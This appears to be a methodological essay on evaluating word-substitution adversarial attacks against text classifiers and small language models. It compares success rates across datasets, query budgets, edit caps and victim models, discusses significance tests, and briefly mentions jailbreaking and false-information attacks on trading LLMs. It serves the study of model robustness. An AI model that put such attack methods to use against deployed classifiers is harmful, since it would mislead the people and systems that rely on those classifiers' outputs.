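Apart from Yahoo, the long texts look harder to attack than the short ones, but the OASIS results suggest almost the opposite. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of 75.1% on Yelp, 61.2% on Yahoo, 44.8% on SST-2 and 36.8% on AG News, using 1,000 queries against DistilBERT.

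The OASIS and PivotAttack papers both test five other attacks on DistilBERT. The table gives the success rates of those five in percent, with the rates at 100 queries corrected for earlier mistakes.

| Attack | SST-2, 100 | Yahoo, 100 | Yelp, 100 | SST-2, 1,000 | Yahoo, 1,000 | Yelp, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 18.9 | 14.1 | 3.4 | 36.6 | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| LeapAttack | 24.8 | 15.6 | 4.0 | 18.7 | 36.8 | 52.0 |
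| TextHacker | 26.1 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| LimeAttack | 26.8 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 31.6 | 30.6 | 19.0 |
| VIWHard | 26.6 | 19.9 | 3.1 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 12.5 |

At 100 queries, SST-2 is the easiest dataset for all five attacks and Yelp is the hardest. At 1,000 queries, the order reverses completely for TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, which start from a heavily changed text. Yelp is still the hardest for LimeAttack and VIWHard, which search for important words first.

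How easy a dataset is to attack also depends on the victim model. Yelp is the easiest of the four datasets for OASIS against four of its five victims, but the hardest against zero-shot Qwen2.5 (40.1%), where AG News is the easiest (60.4%). Yelp is therefore hard only for some combinations of attack, victim and budget.

### One edit or thirteen

A 10% cap allows one changed word in an 18-word MR sentence. With 50 substitutes for each word, the attack has 18 × 50 = 900 candidates. In a 133-word Yelp review, the same cap allows up to 13 changes. If a text has *W* words and the cap allows *m* changes, then:

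*number of candidates = sum, for k from 1 to m, of C(W, k) × 50^k*

Here *C(W, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *W*. For the Yelp review, the total is about 4 × 10³⁹. Part-of-speech filters and protected words reduce both numbers, but the gap is still very large.

A budget of 100 queries covers 11% of the 900 candidates for the MR sentence but only 1.5% of the 6,650 Yelp candidates that change a single word. A single word seldom decides the label of a long review. With BERT as the victim, PivotAttack changed an average of 1.0% of the words, or one or two words, in the Yelp reviews it flipped. It ran out of queries long before it could make 13 changes.

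With 1,000 queries, an attack could try all 900 candidates for the MR sentence. If none worked, more queries wouldn't help under that cap. On Yelp, the extra queries let an attack combine several changes. Against DistilBERT, OASIS changed an average of 4.0% of the words in each Yelp review, or about five words. Its SST-2 average was 6.9%, or one word in a sentence of 14 or 15.

The cap therefore allows more word changes in long texts, but an attack needs enough queries to use them. PivotAttack's own cap rises with the number of unused queries, so it can change more than one word in an MR sentence. This makes short texts easier for PivotAttack than the arithmetic above implies.

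Minimum similarity thresholds also affect short and long texts differently. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.65 on the shorter MR texts and 0.86 on the longer IMDB texts, with BERT as the victim. A threshold of 0.9, as in the OASIS experiments, is therefore likely to reject more successful attacks on short texts. TextAttack's version of TextFooler is instead more lenient on short texts, because it skips the sentence-similarity check on those under 15 words.

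### How many words have to change?

Most of the differences in success rate between datasets disappear when the attack has no query limit. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT with HLBB on eight test sets. Judging by their accuracy figures, the attack flipped between 90% and 99% of BERT's correct predictions on each one. The datasets differ much more in how many words the attack had to change.

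The table's estimate of this number is the average perturbation rate multiplied by the average text length. For comparison, the table also shows how many changes a 10% cap would allow in a text of average length.

| Dataset | Average words | Words changed | Changes allowed by a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| MR | 20 | 2.1 | 2 |
| AG News | 43 | 5.2 | 4 |
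| IMDB | 215 | 6.7 | 21 |
| Yahoo | 150 | 6.8 | 15 |
| Yelp | 152 | 9.7 | 15 |

Attacks on Yelp reviews need more changes than attacks on any other dataset here, but the cap allows them. On AG News, the typical attack needs about five changes and the cap allows only four. This helps explain why, against DistilBERT, OASIS does best on Yelp and worst on AG News.

The estimates don't explain all the differences between tasks. Yahoo has more room under the cap than Yelp, but OASIS does worse on it. HLBB may also change more words than a successful attack needs.

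### The missing short sentences in SST-2

If an attack may change at most 10% of a text's words, it can't change any in a text of nine words or fewer, so it must fail. Liang and colleagues avoided this by sampling only SST-2 sentences of more than 10 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Chen and colleagues mention no such filter, so any sentence of fewer than 10 words in their sample would count as a failed attack.

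Filtering out sentences that are too short to change can raise an attack's success rate considerably. Suppose a sample of 1,000 sentences includes 300 that are too short, and an attack flips half of the other 700. Its success rate is 35% without the filter and 50% with it, although the attack flips the same 350 sentences in both cases.

It is unclear how much this affected OASIS. Both papers report an average length of 8 words for SST-2, but that average probably comes from the training data, which includes many short phrases cut from longer sentences. If Chen and colleagues sampled whole test sentences, few of those sentences may have been too short.

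The filter could even have the opposite effect with PivotAttack, whose rising cap is loosest on short texts. Very short sentences could be among the easiest to flip, so removing them would lower PivotAttack's success rate.

The minimum-length filter makes SST-2 harder to compare with the other datasets. Liang and colleagues describe no minimum length for MR, SNLI or MultiNLI, although a fixed 10% cap would exclude short texts from those datasets too. A fairer comparison would apply the same minimum to every dataset and report how many texts it removed.

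### What length doesn't explain

Yelp and Yahoo texts have similar lengths, but PivotAttack's corrected success rate against BERT is 6.4% on Yelp and 23.8% on Yahoo. The most obvious difference is that Yahoo has nine wrong labels for an attack to reach, while Yelp has one, and some of Yahoo's topics are similar. In Liang and colleagues' prompt for language models, an example question about a girlfriend breaking up has the label "Society & Culture", although "Family & Relationships" is also on the list.

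How clearly the classes differ matters more than how many there are. AG News has four classes, twice as many as Yelp, but its topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology) overlap less than Yahoo's. The BERT model used by Maheshwary and colleagues classified 94.2% of AG News texts correctly, compared with 79.1% of Yahoo texts.

Low clean accuracy can make a dataset easier to attack, even after correcting for the mistakes the classifier made before the attack. If a classifier often gets a kind of text wrong, it may get many other texts of that kind right by only a small margin, so a small edit could change the prediction.

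MultiNLI's matched and mismatched sets are a good test of how genre affects attacks, because they have the same task and the same three classes. BERT's clean accuracy falls from 85.1% on the matched set to 82.2% on the mismatched set, whose genres are unfamiliar. All eight attacks have higher published success rates on the mismatched set. PivotAttack's corrected rate rises from 38.5% to 45.0%, but LeapAttack's barely changes (33.1% to 34.2%). Unfamiliar genres therefore seem to help some attacks much more than others.

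Which of two similar datasets is easier to attack can depend on the classifier. MR and SST-2 both contain single sentences from movie reviews, and the SST-2 filter makes their lengths more similar. PivotAttack's corrected rate against BERT is about 9 points higher on MR, but against ALBERT it is 14 points higher on SST-2.

Some of the difference between tasks may come from how the classifiers were trained or how the texts were sampled. Liang and colleagues report that DistilBERT labels 97.6% of the MR texts correctly, against 85.0% for the larger BERT, possibly because DistilBERT's training data included some of the test sentences. If so, the differences between datasets would partly reflect which sentences each classifier had already seen.

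### Half of an entailment pair

An entailment attack can edit the premise, the hypothesis or both. TextAttack's version of TextFooler edits only the hypothesis. The two entailment examples that Maheshwary and colleagues print for HLBB also leave the premise unchanged, and the short average lengths they report fit hypotheses better than full pairs.

In one of these examples, the premise is "A portion of the nation's income is saved by allowing for capital investment." HLBB replaced "portions" with "fractions" in the hypothesis "The nation's income is divided into portions." BERT's label changed from entailment to neutral, perhaps because the hypothesis no longer shared the word "portion" with the premise.

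The hypothesis has seven words and the whole pair has 20, so this one-word edit exceeds a 10% cap if the cap applies to the hypothesis (14.3%) but not if it applies to the pair (5%).

Jin and colleagues divide the number of changed words by the text length, which they give as 8 words for SNLI and 11 for MultiNLI. These lengths suggest that they count only the hypothesis. The *nli attack* script for HydraText, another attack, explicitly divides by the length of the hypothesis.

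The PivotAttack paper is harder to interpret because the lengths Liang and colleagues give may cover the whole pair for SNLI but only the hypothesis for MultiNLI. PivotAttack's average perturbation rate on SNLI is 7.9%, but changing even one word of an eight-word hypothesis would be a rate of 12.5%. They may have divided by the length of the whole pair, or the average may include pairs that BERT misclassified before any edit. The successful attacks could also have been mainly on longer hypotheses.

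Entailment attacks have few words to change. TextFooler does not change common words such as "the", "is" and "into", which leaves four words in the hypothesis about the nation's income. With 50 substitutes each, those four words give only 200 one-word candidates, so 100 queries could test half of them. A small query budget is therefore more useful on entailment than on long reviews.

The available substitutes can matter even more. Yoo and colleagues ran greedy search against BERT in three search spaces with no query limit, with these success rates in percent:

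| Dataset | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 19.8 | 87.3 | 49.6 |
| MR | 20.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 |
| Yelp | 39.5 | 93.2 | 63.2 |

SNLI is harder to attack than MR with GloVe and WordNet substitutes but easier with HowNet substitutes. Some of the extra prediction flips with HowNet may come from edits that change the correct label. Yelp is the easiest to attack with all three, as expected from the length argument when queries are unlimited.

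Altered SNLI texts also fool other classifiers much more often than altered IMDB texts do. Maheshwary and colleagues tested other models on texts that HLBB had altered to fool BERT. On IMDB, WordCNN's accuracy fell from 89.2% on unmodified texts to 85.0% on the altered ones. On SNLI, the accuracy of ESIM, an entailment classifier, fell from 86.0% to 53.0%.

HLBB changed about 17% of the words on SNLI and only 3% on IMDB, so the SNLI edits were more likely to disturb any classifier. This is a more likely main reason for the difference than the edits changing the correct labels, because evaluators gave 92% of a sample of altered SNLI texts their original label, against 96% for IMDB.

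### Are some texts easy for every attack?

Some texts in a dataset are much easier to attack than others, which the dataset's average doesn't show. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) looked for the smallest change in meaning to each text that would fool the classifier, using the attack's own distance measure. They called a text attackable if this distance was below a strict threshold and robust if it was above a looser one.

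In one study of SST-2 and a dataset of tweets labeled with six emotions, a classifier's confidence was a poor predictor of which texts were easy to attack. On SST-2, low confidence identified attackable texts with an F1 score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect. A small neural network trained to recognize attackable texts scored 0.46, even though it had not seen the classifier under attack during training.

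The network's advantage disappeared when Raina and Gales switched from TextFooler to BAE. Texts that were easy to attack with one method were only slightly more likely to be easy with the other. When they ranked the texts by the smallest change each attack needed to succeed, the two rankings had a correlation between 0.03 and 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

One explanation for the low correlation between TextFooler and BAE is that they allow different edits. A word in a review may have a suitable replacement among the BERT suggestions BAE uses but none among its neighbors in the counter-fitted vectors TextFooler uses. The attacks also measure distance differently, since TextFooler uses word and sentence similarity and BAE uses only sentence similarity. The low correlation may therefore exaggerate how much they disagree.

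Different attacks succeed on different texts. TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and an improved genetic attack each succeeded on 61% to 85% of the SST-2 texts that four classifiers had labeled correctly. At least one of the four attacks succeeded on 96% to 98% of those texts.

Some texts still seem to be hard for all four attacks. Against BERT, the attacks failed on 19.3%, 36.1%, 21.8% and 19.4% of the texts. If these failures were unrelated, all four attacks would fail on only about 0.3% of the texts (0.193 × 0.361 × 0.218 × 0.194), but they all failed on 3.9%. The other three classifiers show the same pattern, so the attacks' failures overlap somewhat more on the most robust texts than the low correlations suggest.

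Similar attacks are probably more likely to succeed on the same texts. Chen and colleagues compared which of 100 MR texts each attack could flip, and found strong overlap between HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which are all outside-in attacks.

Similar classifiers also share weaknesses. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. When someone had trained one classifier further to make another, 71.3% of the altered texts that fooled the first also fooled the second. A text's difficulty therefore depends on both the attack and the classifier, so choosing texts that are equally hard for one attack wouldn't make them equally hard for another.

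### Adjusting for difficulty

Researchers can remove much of the effect of length by sampling texts of similar lengths. For example, they could compare Yelp and Yahoo using only texts of 120 to 160 words, and MR and SST-2 using only sentences of 15 to 25 words. For entailment, they should match the lengths of the hypotheses if the attack can't edit the premise.

Length-matched samples may be less typical of their datasets. Yelp reviews of 20 words can be compared directly with MR, but the result would be weak evidence about ordinary Yelp reviews. Another option is to plot the success rate against text length within each dataset, as Yoo and colleagues do for the number of queries.

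Setting the query budget per word would help attacks on long texts when budgets are small. If Yelp reviews got as many queries per word as PivotAttack has on MR, an average review would get about 740 queries, enough to cover 11% of its one-word candidates, the same share as on MR. But a 10% cap would still allow 13 changes in that review, so attacks on long texts would keep the advantage of being able to change more words.

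Giving every text the same number of changes still alters a larger share of a short text than of a long one. One changed word is 5.6% of an 18-word sentence and 0.8% of a 133-word review. Researchers have to decide whether to compare equal numbers of edits or equal shares of the text, because they can't hold both constant across different lengths.

A random control measures difficulty more directly. The table shows the success rate of Yoo and colleagues' random word order against BERT, divided by the success rate of the best search method in the same search space.

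| Dataset | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| MR | 81% | 59% | 81% |
| Yelp | 63% | 75% | 72% |

On SNLI, random order does about nine-tenths as well as the best method, so a high success rate there is weak evidence of a good search. On Yelp, a search method can improve more on random order. The random-order control uses the same texts, victim model and substitutes, so it accounts for several causes of difficulty at once, including ones that researchers haven't identified.

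Researchers still have to choose whether to compare an attack with its control in percentage points or in proportion. Against WordLSTM, replacing PivotAttack's chosen words with random ones lowers its corrected success rate from 12.1% to 8.8% on Yelp and from 36.7% to 30.8% on MR. Choosing the words therefore adds more percentage points on MR (5.9 against 3.3) but a larger proportional gain on Yelp (37% against 19%). Reporting the success rates of both the attack and its control lets readers make either comparison.

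For ranking attacks across tasks, ranks within each dataset can be more informative than an average of success rates. Datasets where the attacks' scores vary widely have the most influence on an average. Liang and colleagues' results for WordLSTM give an example, in percent:

| Attack | Yelp | Yahoo | Amazon | MR | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 11.1 | 37.9 | 17.6 | 41.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
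| LeapAttack | 10.9 | 36.4 | 15.0 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 28.2 |

LeapAttack has the higher average across the five datasets, but it leads only on the two made up of single sentences. HLBB leads on the three with longer texts. The same split appears with BERT and WordCNN as the victim models.

Ranks also omit the size of each lead. HLBB's lead of 0.2 points on Yelp counts as much as LeapAttack's lead of 6.4 points on SST-2, so papers that report ranks should also report the success rates for each dataset.

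## When is a difference between two attacks large enough to trust?

HLBB's lead of 0.2 points over LeapAttack on Yelp is two reviews in 1,000, and another sample of reviews could easily reverse it. Researchers attack a few hundred texts to estimate how an attack would do on all texts of that kind, so every success rate has some sampling error. The usual measure is the standard error:

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

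The standard error of a success rate *p* measured on *n* texts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 texts and a rate of 25%, it is 1.4 points. For the difference between two such rates from separate samples, it is 1.9 points. If two attacks are equally good, chance produces a gap of more than about two standard errors, or about 4 points here, only one time in 20. Researchers commonly call a gap larger than this "significant".

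On SNLI, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 25.8% for PivotAttack and 25.5% for HyGloadAttack. That gap is about a sixth of a standard error, which is too small to show that either attack is better. On MR with BERT as the victim, PivotAttack's success rate is 47.5% and HyGloadAttack's is 41.3%, a gap of 2.8 standard errors.

The table shows the smallest gap, in percentage points, that reaches the threshold when the two samples are separate.

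| Texts per attack | Rates near 10% | Rates near 25% | Rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

PivotAttack ranks first, without a tie, in 35 of the 40 combinations of victim and classification dataset. Only three of those leads are significant by this standard: BERT on MR, and DistilBERT on MR and SST-2. The 35 first places are still some evidence that PivotAttack is better, because eight equally good attacks would each come first about five times. But the victims presumably share the same texts on each dataset, so one lucky sample could help PivotAttack against several victims. A looser cap on changed words, if PivotAttack had one, would also help it in every combination.

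The reversal between TextFooler and TextBugger in the LBA experiments looks reliable on MR but could be chance on Yelp. Guo and colleagues sampled 500 texts per dataset. On MR, TextBugger's lead at the smallest budget and TextFooler's lead at the largest both exceed three standard errors. On Yelp, TextFooler's lead at the largest budget is only 1.4 standard errors. At the middle budget, the two attacks' rates on Yelp correspond to 308 and 307 out of 487 reviews.

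### Testing two attacks on the same texts

These calculations treat the two samples as separate, but most papers run every attack on the same texts. A sample with many easy reviews then raises both success rates, so much of the sampling error cancels out of the difference. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the attacks text by text.

McNemar's test is the standard choice when each result is a success or a failure. It uses only the texts on which the attacks disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares models on shared test items, gives the formula as:

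*statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)*

For attacks, *b* is the number of texts that only the first attack flips and *c* is the number that only the second flips. A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose attack A flips 280 of 1,000 texts and attack B flips 250. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Mostly the same texts | Mostly different texts |
|---|---|---|
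| Both attacks flip the label | 220 | 70 |
| Only A does | 60 | 210 |
| Only B does | 30 | 180 |
| Neither does | 690 | 540 |
| McNemar's statistic | 29² ÷ 90 = 9.3 | 29² ÷ 390 = 2.2 |

The success rates are the same in both columns, but the difference between the attacks is significant only in the first. An unpaired test would not find that difference significant, because three points is only 1.5 standard errors.

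When the attacks disagree on only a few texts, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss between the two attacks, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes.

Readers can sometimes tell from the success rates alone whether a difference is significant. On SNLI, PivotAttack flipped about 258 texts and HyGloadAttack about 255. At best, PivotAttack flipped all of HyGloadAttack's texts and three more. Even that would not be significant, because three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time. A lead needs at least six texts to pass the exact test, and 12 of PivotAttack's 35 leads are five texts or fewer.

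On MR, the worst case for PivotAttack is that one attack flipped 475 texts and the other flipped 413 different ones, with no overlap. The statistic would then be 61² ÷ 888 = 4.2, which still passes. These counts are approximate because the published rates are averages over three runs.

The paired test is also unaffected by texts the victim model misclassified before any attack. If a paper counts those texts as successes for every attack, the test ignores them because the attacks agree on them.

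Pairing can make a test much more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared language models on shared questions and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. For attacks with rates near 25%, the standard error of the difference would then be 1.4 points instead of 1.9, and about five of PivotAttack's leads would pass the test instead of three. These estimates assume that attacks agree with each other as much as language models do, which is unknown.

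*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever practicable, and clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. SNLI has such groups because several hypotheses share each premise. If an attack succeeds on one hypothesis, it may be more likely to succeed on the others, so 1,000 SNLI pairs can contain less information than 1,000 unrelated texts.

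Testing every pair of attacks also raises the chance of a false alarm. Eight attacks make 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce 1.4 false alarms on average for each victim model and dataset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by fitting one statistical model to all the scores together. A simpler remedy is to choose one comparison in advance, such as the new attack against the strongest known one.

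None of these tests can correct for unequal rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements". Their main example is jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), but the point applies here too. TextHoaxer's 5.8% and 97% on Yelp are many standard errors apart, but most of that gap comes from the difference in rules.

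### What do three runs add?

Liang et al. and Chen et al. average their results over three runs, but neither paper reports how much the runs differed. Repeating a run on the same texts shows how much an attack's random choices matter, such as which words it replaces first, but not how the attack would do on other texts.

Suppose an attack always flips 200 of 1,000 texts, never flips 700, and flips each of the other 100 half the time. Its average success rate is 25%, and repeated runs on the same texts typically land within about half a point of that. Three runs might give 24.6%, 25.1% and 25.4%, but this spread leaves out the variation from the choice of texts. With that included, the standard error is 1.37 points for one run and 1.31 for the average of three. Attacking 3,000 different texts once each would lower it to 0.8.

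Zhan and colleagues say each of their two-run averages is based on 1,000 examples. If the second run used new texts, averaging the runs reduces both kinds of error.

### Similar success rates, different texts

Two attacks that each flip 40 of 100 texts may flip the same 40 or flip none in common. Chen and colleagues found strong overlap between HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack on 100 MR texts, but they showed it only as shading in a matrix, which allows a rough comparison but doesn't give the actual counts that McNemar's test needs.

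The OASIS chain's success rates give a rough idea of the missing numbers. On SST-2 with WordCNN as the victim, HQA-Attack flips 36.5% of the labels and VIWHard flips 32.9%. The chain, which starts with these two attacks, flips 52.3%. Out of every 1,000 texts, the later attacks therefore flipped about 158 that HQA-Attack had missed, although some of these may be due to the extra attempts.

With DistilBERT as the victim, the same chain improves on HQA-Attack by only one point, from 43.8% to 44.8%. VIWHard flips 25.8% by itself, so probably either it succeeds mostly on texts that HQA-Attack also flips, or the chain has too few queries left by the time VIWHard runs.

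Researchers could settle whether a difference between two attacks is large enough to trust by publishing each attack's success or failure on every text. The Ukrainian grammar study released its raw scores for all 19 models, so anyone can recompute its tables without rerunning the models.

### Had the victims already seen the texts?

Sampling error can also help identify suspicious victim models. The table compares clean accuracy, in percent, on the two datasets of movie-review sentences.

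| Victim | Paper | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Zhan and colleagues | 87.4 | 92.3 |
| BERT | Liang and colleagues | 85.0 | 98.6 |
| DistilBERT | Liang and colleagues | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| ALBERT | Liang and colleagues | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Liang and colleagues | 97.0 | 95.8 |

If BERT's true accuracy on SST-2 were 92.3%, a score of 98.6% on 1,000 texts would be more than seven standard errors too high. DistilBERT's lead over BERT on MR is also odd, because DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT and usually does slightly worse.

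That the classifiers had trained on some of the attacked texts is only an inference, but the paper's description of its data makes it plausible. Liang and colleagues drew their SST-2 sentences at random from the corpus and don't say which part they used. The corpus has about 70,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts, so a random draw from all of it would consist almost entirely of training texts. (Leaving out short sentences would change that share somewhat.)

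The MR texts came from the data released with HLBB, so they need a different explanation. SST-2 was built from the same collection of sentences as MR. If DistilBERT had been trained on SST-2, its training data could have included many of the MR test sentences and their labels.

The LBA experiments may have the same problem. Guo and colleagues' percentages for BERT on MR are consistent with counts out of 482 texts. If those were the texts that BERT classified correctly out of 500, its clean accuracy was 96.4%. But their IMDB percentages are consistent with counts out of only 268, so some texts may have been left out for other reasons.

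A classifier is often more confident about texts it trained on, which could make their labels harder to flip. After correction for mistakes made before the attack, PivotAttack flips 38.2% of BERT's labels on MR but only 31.9% of DistilBERT's. On SST-2, where both classifiers have the same suspiciously high accuracy, the corrected rates are 29.6% for BERT and 31.4% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT may look more robust than BERT on MR because it had seen more of the sentences in training.

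This kind of overlap does less harm to a ranking of attacks on a single classifier, because the classifier has the same advantage against each attack. Researchers can check for overlap by searching the training data for the attacked texts.

### Do rankings carry over to language models?

Most of the language models in the 2026 attack papers are small. Liang and colleagues use versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues use LLaMA 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion. Guo and colleagues also attack a model they call GPT-4o, but the version they list, GPT-4o-mini-tts, is a speech-generation model, so it is unclear which model they tested.

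Attacks can rank very differently even on the same language model. Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. The table gives the success rates on SST-2, in percent.

| Attack | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2 | 22.9 |
| VIWHard | 45.4 | 17.7 |
| LeapAttack | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| TextHacker | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| TextHoaxer | 11.6 | 29.2 |
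| SSPAttack | 10.6 | 23.9 |

On one dataset, LimeAttack beats HQA-Attack by 29 points against the zero-shot model but loses by 15 points after the model is fine-tuned. Both gaps are far larger than sampling error, and the order also reverses on the other three datasets. The inside-out attacks, LimeAttack and VIWHard, do best against the zero-shot model, while outside-in attacks do best against the fine-tuned one.

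That pattern may not hold for larger models. Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who measured noise in evaluations) attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. On GPT-4o, HQA-Attack beats LimeAttack 32.4% to 23.1% on tweets labeled by emotion and 36.3% to 31.1% on movie reviews with five sentiment classes. But LimeAttack's texts stay closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 against about 0.95 for HQA-Attack. Edit limits like those in OASIS might therefore change the order.

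GPT-4.1, the newer model, was not consistently harder to fool than GPT-4o. On the movie reviews, Wang and colleagues' own one-query attack flipped 32.0% of GPT-4o's labels and 50.8% of GPT-4.1's. In the paper's GPT-4.1 results, HQA-Attack has the same success rate, similarity score and query count on both datasets, and LeapAttack's figures also match across the two datasets. This may be a copying error, so those results are a poor basis for a ranking.

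LBA's advantage over its rivals carries over better to language models. With the smallest query budgets, it changes fewer words than TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack against all three language models on both MR and Yelp. But it changes a much larger share of words against the model listed as GPT-4o than against BERT. On Yelp, the share rises from 8% to 22%, so a 10% cap would probably reject many more of its successful attacks.

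### Prompt wording and random answers

A language model can give different answers to the same text, so an attack that stops at the first changed label may count a success that its edits didn't cause. If a model gives a different label 0.1% of the time on unedited text, the chance of seeing at least one such label is about 10% after 100 independent queries and 63% after 1,000.

As a useful control, researchers could submit the unmodified text as many times as the attack queries the model and count how often the label changes. They could also resubmit each successful adversarial text several times and accept it only if the model usually mislabels it.

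Guo and colleagues set the temperature of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna to 0.1 to make their output less random. Wang warns that a low temperature can change a model's average score and recommends averaging over repeated answers instead.

The prompt is another source of variation. Liang and colleagues' sentiment prompt asks only for a 0 or a 1. Their Yahoo prompt lists ten topics and includes sample questions with answers, so most researchers would call it few-shot rather than zero-shot. Some of the difference between the results on the two tasks may come from the prompts. Running each attack with several reasonable prompts would show whether its rank depends on the wording.

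Free-form answers can also make it unclear whether a label is wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a model may answer "happy" when the list of emotions offers only "joy". They count an attack as successful whenever the label changes, so a switch from "joy" to "happy" could count even though the model's judgment is essentially the same.

### What about newer models?

Published rankings of word-substitution attacks don't seem to cover models newer than the GPT-4 generation. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write the altered texts and tests GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks.

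The closest result for a later model comes from a different kind of attack, in which researchers fed false information to language models that make trading decisions (*Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026). The average success rate was almost the same for GPT-4o (44%) and GPT-5 (45%), but the ranking of the attacks changed. False facts worked best on GPT-4o, at 93%, but fell to 43% on GPT-5. False structured signals never worked on GPT-4o but were the most effective type on GPT-5, at 60%.

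The GPT-5 test used only five stocks with three repetitions each, so small differences between its attack types mean little. The rise from 0% to 60% is harder to attribute to chance. It is a reason not to assume that a ranking from GPT-4o still holds on GPT-5, though it doesn't show how synonym swaps would rank there.
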